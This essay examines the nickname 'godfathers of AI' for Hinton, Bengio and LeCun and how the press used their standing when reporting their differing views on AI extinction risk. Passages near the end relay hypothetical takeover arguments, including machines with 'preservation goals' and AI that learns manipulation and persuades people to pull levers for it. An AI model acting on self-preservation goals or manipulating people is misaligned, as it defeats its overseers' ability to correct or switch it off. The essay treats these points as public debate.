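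The godfather of a crime family has followers who owe him their positions. McLellan was joking, but Onstad's profile also gives this meaning some support. She reported that dozens of Hinton's former students had become prominent at Facebook, Google, Apple and Uber and in universities, and she called them "disciples". Hinton told her that he could choose from the best students because so few other people believed in his approach. This kind of influence is real, though it would not appear in a list of inventions. It fits Hinton much better than the other two, which may be why he had the name to himself at first.

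Most readers probably take "godfathers" to mean simply that these men founded the field. That is the least accurate meaning, and it has become less accurate as the name has been applied to a broader field. Wired called Hinton the godfather of neural networks in 2013. By 2016 he was being called the godfather of deep learning, a small change. RE•WORK, The Verge and BGR then called all three men godfathers of AI, a field that also includes the hand-written rules and logic that Hinton spent his career arguing against.

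Hinton told Bartlett that researchers had been pursuing rival ideas about how to build AI since the 1950s. He was born in December 1947, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, so he was a child when they began. The same entry nonetheless gives his nickname as "the Godfather of AI". His university called him the godfather of deep learning for years, then the Godfather of AI in *The Godfather in Conversation*, an interview about his fears for the technology. INSEAD's recent biography, *Yann LeCun*, still uses the older version, calling LeCun "a godfather of deep learning".

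Ordinary readers now usually take "AI" to mean chatbots and image generators, which run on neural networks. The broad version of the nickname, "Godfather of AI," is therefore a fair description of the people whose work led to those products, though it is poor history of the field. ACM's headline was more careful than either version, because a father of the deep learning *revolution* is someone who brought about its success, but did not necessarily invent the methods.

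### The laureates and their critics

Hinton told The Daily Telegraph that he felt "slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather". He seems to have got used to it. When Bartlett said that people called him the godfather of AI, he replied, "Yes, they do."

Bengio has been wary of the reverence around Hinton, though not necessarily of the nickname. "He's not a god. He's fallible," he told Onstad, who wrote that Bengio had watched his friend's rise to celebrity with some concern. LeCun told Vanian, for the newsletter that celebrated the three as godfathers, "It's not like we have a monopoly on good ideas," but he was talking about future uses of the technology, not about who deserved credit for it.

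The critics mostly object to how credit was distributed, and the nickname is a small part of their complaint. In his 2015 critique, Schmidhuber argued that whoever popularises a method should get credit for popularising it "(but not for inventing it)". "Godfather" obscures that distinction because readers can't tell from it whether LeCun invented the convolutional network, improved it or persuaded others to use it. As a result, Fukushima is overlooked.

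In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus objected to a Wall Street Journal headline that presented LeCun as a lone genius, and he accused LeCun of letting people credit him with ideas that other researchers had first. Calling three people "godfathers" at least credits more than one person, but it still leaves others out. Rumelhart, Krizhevsky and Sutskever each did work without which Hinton's reputation would be much smaller, and none of them was called a godfather in the headlines of March 2019.

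The word "godfather" also refers to a man, so a list of "godfathers" has no obvious place for Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet team. Journalists have since started calling her the "godmother of AI". That gives her some of the recognition she was missing, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that such titles leave room for only a few people, while deep learning had hundreds of contributors.

A headline writer who calls the three men "godfathers" makes a claim about their rank and importance, whether or not the story supports it. The usual defence is that the name is convenient. Few newspaper readers in 2019 could have said who Yoshua Bengio was, and "godfathers of AI" was a three-word explanation of why they might care. "Turing Award winners" would have been more exact, but it means little to people outside computing. "Pioneers" was just as short, however, and the Times and the Associated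 Press used it.

Metz almost certainly knew the name in 2019. He was working at Wired when the magazine used it in 2013, and a photograph in Onstad's profile shows him on stage with Hinton at a Google conference in Toronto in autumn 2017. He may have disliked the name or just not needed it.

It is harder to establish when Metz first used "godfather" himself. The word appeared in the headline of his May 2023 article about Hinton's departure from Google. In October 2024, another newspaper reprinted his interview with Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize, under the headline *The Godfather of AI*. Editors usually write headlines, so neither case shows that Metz chose the word.

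## How the laureates' standing was used in reporting on AI risk

When Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won the Turing Award, all three thought losing control of AI was at most a distant problem. Four years later Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could cause human extinction. Reporters cited the award and the "godfather" nickname to explain why those warnings mattered, and LeCun's disagreement got attention for the same reason.

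### What they said before 2020

In his 2018 interview with Onstad, Hinton said that a takeover by computers was "not something I'm going to have to deal with in my lifetime". He worried more about what people would do with AI. He had signed a petition asking the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, and he had refused a seat on a board connected to Canada's electronic intelligence agency.

Two days after the award announcement, New York University's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2019), quoted LeCun as calling a robot takeover "completely unrealistic". "Nobody is actually worried about this who knows anything about it," he said, though he added "at least right now". He was concerned about governments using face recognition to spy on their citizens, which he said China was already doing.

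Metz left AI risk out of his report on the award, but two days later The New York Times published a profile of Bengio, *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019), in which he discussed it. Bengio wanted an international treaty against autonomous weapons. He called the fear of machines turning on their creators "ridiculous", because he thought people were projecting their own psychology onto machines. He had also told Nature that self-regulation by companies wouldn't work, according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019). The Washington Post's story on the award, which the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted as *Artificial-intelligence pioneers win $1 million Turing Award*, had one sentence about fears of mass automation and lost jobs.

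LeCun explained his reasons that September in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people associate intelligence with a desire for power because both helped our primate ancestors reproduce. AI systems, they wrote, have no survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They expected new weapons, unemployment and inequality to cause more trouble than an AI takeover.

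### Hinton leaves Google

*‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), published on 1 May, reported that Hinton had resigned to speak freely about AI risk. Metz establishes Hinton's authority before giving the details. He calls Hinton a pioneer in the first sentence, and in the second credits him and two graduate students with "the intellectual foundation" for the systems that the biggest technology companies were counting on. Later he recounts Hinton's early faith in neural networks, the $44 million sale to Google and the Turing Award.

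Much of this repeats the 2019 story of persistence, but now the story may also make readers more willing to believe Hinton about the dangers of neural networks, because he was right about the technology when few people agreed. This time Metz names the students, Sutskever and Krizhevsky. His sentence on the award refers to Bengio and LeCun only as "two other longtime collaborators", so readers don't learn there that one of them disagreed with Hinton.

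Metz wrote that a part of Hinton "now regrets his life's work", but Hinton's own quoted words were milder. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (December 2024), he said he wished he had worried sooner about the threat to humanity, but he didn't say he wished he had never done the work.

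Hinton's immediate concern in the article was that fake pictures, videos and text would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. He also thought AI might take over many jobs, and he feared "robot soldiers". Later, he worried, AI systems would learn unexpected behaviour from the data they analysed, which would matter more once companies let the systems run code they had written themselves. He thought competition between Google and Microsoft made these dangers harder to stop, and that governments couldn't check for secret AI work as easily as they can for nuclear weapons. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

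Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that the company remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI" and was learning to understand emerging risks. He didn't address any of Hinton's specific fears.

In a tweet the same day, reproduced in Android Central's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google, fears where things are headed* (2023), Hinton objected that Metz's story implied he had left Google in order to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which had "acted very responsibly". Metz had also given that reason near the top of the story, but he reported that Hinton hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, so readers could easily infer the motive Hinton denied.

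Other outlets also used the nickname when they reported the news. Fortune (2023) described Hinton that day as "often referred to as 'the Godfather of A.I.'", almost exactly Metz's phrase. The Associated Press used the name in a headline the next day, *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), and Smithsonian Magazine published *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* within the week. Journalists had used the name for years, but Metz's headline attached it to a warning.

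### Two worried godfathers and a third

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the field signed it. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that two of the three Turing Award winners had signed and that LeCun had not. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the signatories included "two of the three so-called 'Godfathers of AI'" and that the organisers had put them at the top of the list.

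The next day the BBC published *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, which quoted him: "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going." About half an hour later, editors moved the paragraphs on Hinton and LeCun, each introduced as a fellow "godfather", further up the page. Fortune and others repeated the story. Bengio later wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the headline was "a statement I never made". He said he had been trying to describe how hard it was to ask whether his work still matched his values. His account conflicts with the BBC's direct quotation, and only a recording could settle whether he said "lost", but his longer explanation is a better guide to what he thought.

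LeCun responded in June at a Paris event held by his employer, Meta. He told the BBC that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous", Digital Trends reported in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, but thought people could still switch it off, or choose not to build it if it looked unsafe.

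Reporters who treated the three laureates as a group sometimes confused who had said what. Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, but Hinton did not, as Metz reported. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* nevertheless attributed to Hinton the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which Metz had quoted from the letter. The BBC wrote that Hinton had signed "the same warnings" as Bengio, although Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Smithsonian Magazine listed LeCun among the signatories, which is almost certainly wrong, since he publicly opposed slowing research down. Fortune began its story on Bengio by saying that all three godfathers were warning the industry to slow down, but later in the story reported that LeCun rejected any delay.

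### Where the three men stand now

Bengio's views have changed the most. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on keeping control of AI. He says he understood the argument but still felt good about his own research. That changed within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, because it had mastered language far sooner than he expected. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but by the time he wrote his essay he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. More recently, according to Fortune, he has warned that companies could cause human extinction by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own, which is close to the scenario he had called ridiculous.

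In December 2024, Hinton told Nobel Prize interviewers that there was a 50 percent chance AI would be smarter than people within about 4 to 19 years. He called anyone crazy who was sure that AI would take over or sure that it wouldn't. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor still introduced him as one of the "Godfathers of AI".

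LeCun's view has hardly changed. In Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (May 2026), he says that human-level AI isn't coming soon and that the heads of AI companies have an interest in exaggerating the power of their products. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that is developing an alternative to large language models and has raised $1.03 billion from its first investors. He therefore has an interest too, because his company will do better if investors come to doubt language models.

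### What a laureate's warning is worth

One reason to take such warnings seriously is the laureates' knowledge of the technology. Hinton said in the Nobel interview that scientists understand it much better than politicians or the public do. His and Bengio's warnings also went at least partly against their own interests, since Hinton gave up a job and both men had to admit that the work they were famous for might do great harm. Hinton also considered how his job affected his credibility. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that praise for Google would be "much more credible" once he no longer worked there.

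It is easy to overstate what Hinton gave up by leaving Google. He was 75, the job was part-time, and he had already sold his company. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Leaving did let him say much more, and it means readers needn't suspect him of advertising his employer's products, a suspicion that does apply to the company executives who signed the extinction statement.

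However, inventing a method doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effects. Hinton had the same expertise in 2018, when he didn't expect to face the issue of AI risk in his lifetime, as in 2023, when he left Google over it. Anyone who relied on his reputation alone would have had to believe him both times. The evidence had changed between those years, chiefly through the performance of large language models, and other people can examine it for themselves.

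Bengio gives a deeper reason for caution, which is that AI researchers normally settle disputes by experiment, but nobody has any experience of machines more capable than people. Predicting what such machines would do is closer to social science, where a career in neural networks helps less. LeCun was blunter about forecasts of job losses, telling his followers not to listen to the heads of AI companies or to "Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", and to ask economists instead. Capacity quoted this advice in an article that also recommended LeCun's opinion on the grounds that he was an architect of AI.

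The online forum post *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* argued that Hinton's worry only refutes the claim that no serious person in the field is worried, and has no bearing on whether the worry is justified. The first point is right, and LeCun had made that claim in the week of the award. The second goes a little too far. When someone who knows a subject well changes his mind against his own interests, that is some reason to look at his arguments again, though it can't replace them.

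### Testing "two out of three"

News reports that counted signatures mostly left readers to draw the conclusion. The implied argument is that these three people know the most about modern AI and two of them fear it could destroy humanity, so the fear is probably sound.

The premise about knowledge is the weakest, because ACM honoured the three for breakthroughs in neural networks and didn't assess their judgement about the future. A different committee could also have honoured other people, and Schmidhuber has named many candidates.

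Two of the laureates, Hinton and Bengio, did sign the extinction statement, but this shows less agreement than it seems to, because a person could sign it while thinking the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent. Bengio told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but he described Hinton as a pessimist and himself as more of an optimist.

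Three people are also a very small sample. If 30 percent of qualified researchers shared the fear, the probability that at least two of three chosen at random would share it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about one in five. If 70 percent shared it, the probability would be 0.784. Finding two out of three therefore favours the second figure over the first by less than four to one. Even this assumes that the men made up their minds independently, which they didn't entirely do. Hinton and Bengio are old friends, and Bengio cites a talk by Hinton for one of his main arguments, that digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can.

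A survey is a better way to find out what researchers think. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Answering one version of a question about AI risk, they gave a median probability of 5 percent that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hinton's 10 percent is higher than that but far from extreme, and the typical researcher didn't agree with LeCun that the danger was ridiculous.

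About 15 percent of those invited took part in the survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Other participants estimated the chance of the same outcome happening specifically because people couldn't control AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the outcome from any cause, even though an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause. Researchers evidently don't have firm numbers in mind, which is a reason to be careful with the laureates' numbers too.

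The dispute depends on two questions that counting laureates on each side can't answer: whether a machine would seek power, and whether an off switch is enough. LeCun says a machine has no reason to seek power, because it didn't evolve. Hinton answers that systems learn from what people have written, including "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", and so could learn manipulation without evolving it. He also doubts that an off switch is enough, because a system that can't pull levers itself can persuade people to pull them. Hinton's point about learning shows that LeCun's reasoning is incomplete, since evolution isn't the only possible source of such behaviour. But Hinton doesn't show that dangerous behaviour is likely, or that engineers couldn't detect it in time.

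### Whose warnings get heard

Other critics objected more to the attention Hinton got than to what he said. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job there in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In March 2023 she and her co-authors criticised the pause letter for dwelling on imaginary future systems while companies were exploiting workers and concentrating power. On 2 May CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton about Gebru, and Hinton answered that her concerns were different from his and less serious for the survival of humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had helped organise protests at Google before she left in 2019. She responded to Hinton's remark in Fast Company a few days later, saying he hadn't supported colleagues who took risks to raise concerns earlier.

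Hinton's remark explains why he ranks the dangers as he does, but Whittaker's complaint was about whether he had supported people at his own company. Hinton gave a fuller answer on discrimination in the Nobel interview. He called it a very important problem, but said he worried about it less than other people do because engineers can freeze an AI system and measure its bias, which they can't do with a parole board. Measuring bias doesn't remove it, though, and a company has to be willing to measure it.

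The coverage partly supports the critics. The Associated Press said that the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention". In the same story, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute asked whose needs were "front and center" in discussions of risk, and said that AI was already making existing inequality worse. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the BBC that people should focus on "very concrete harms" such as biased systems and predictive policing. Neither woman was shut out of the coverage, but both were reacting to news that a laureate had made.

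LeCun's disagreement may have made this worse. A reporter who wanted balance could quote him against Hinton and Bengio, and the argument then became about whether AI would take over. That left no obvious place for people who thought the takeover debate was itself a distraction.

### Did the 2019 article shape this coverage?

The 2019 article, like every other report on the award, came before the warnings. Reporters in 2023 grouped the three men together, as Metz had, but they could have taken the grouping from ACM, which created it, or from any outlet that covered the prize.

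Smithsonian Magazine reused Metz's article directly, quoting Hinton's 2019 remark to the Times about shouting matches with his adviser to show that he had persisted against opposition. Biographical material that Metz had published without a warning about AI thus helped to introduce one four years later. By October 2025 this way of introducing Hinton was so familiar that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) said his rise had "reached mythic status", then listed his prizes before turning to his campaign.

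One borrowed quotation doesn't make the article a cause of the coverage. Without the article, ACM would still have honored the three men together, ChatGPT would still have alarmed two of them, and Hinton's resignation would still have been news. Reporters were also asking the laureates about risk before the award. Nature interviewed Bengio in January 2019, and he had already written that governments and the media wanted his opinion "because of my role as a pioneer", as Common Dreams reported.

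Metz himself is a more likely link than his article. He had followed Hinton for years and written a book about him and his colleagues, and in April 2023 Hinton gave him a long interview at home in Toronto. Both the 2019 article and the story of Hinton's resignation came out of that acquaintance. Counting whom newspapers quoted on AI risk before and after the award could show whether the prize raised the laureates' share, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of Metz's article from that of the prize.
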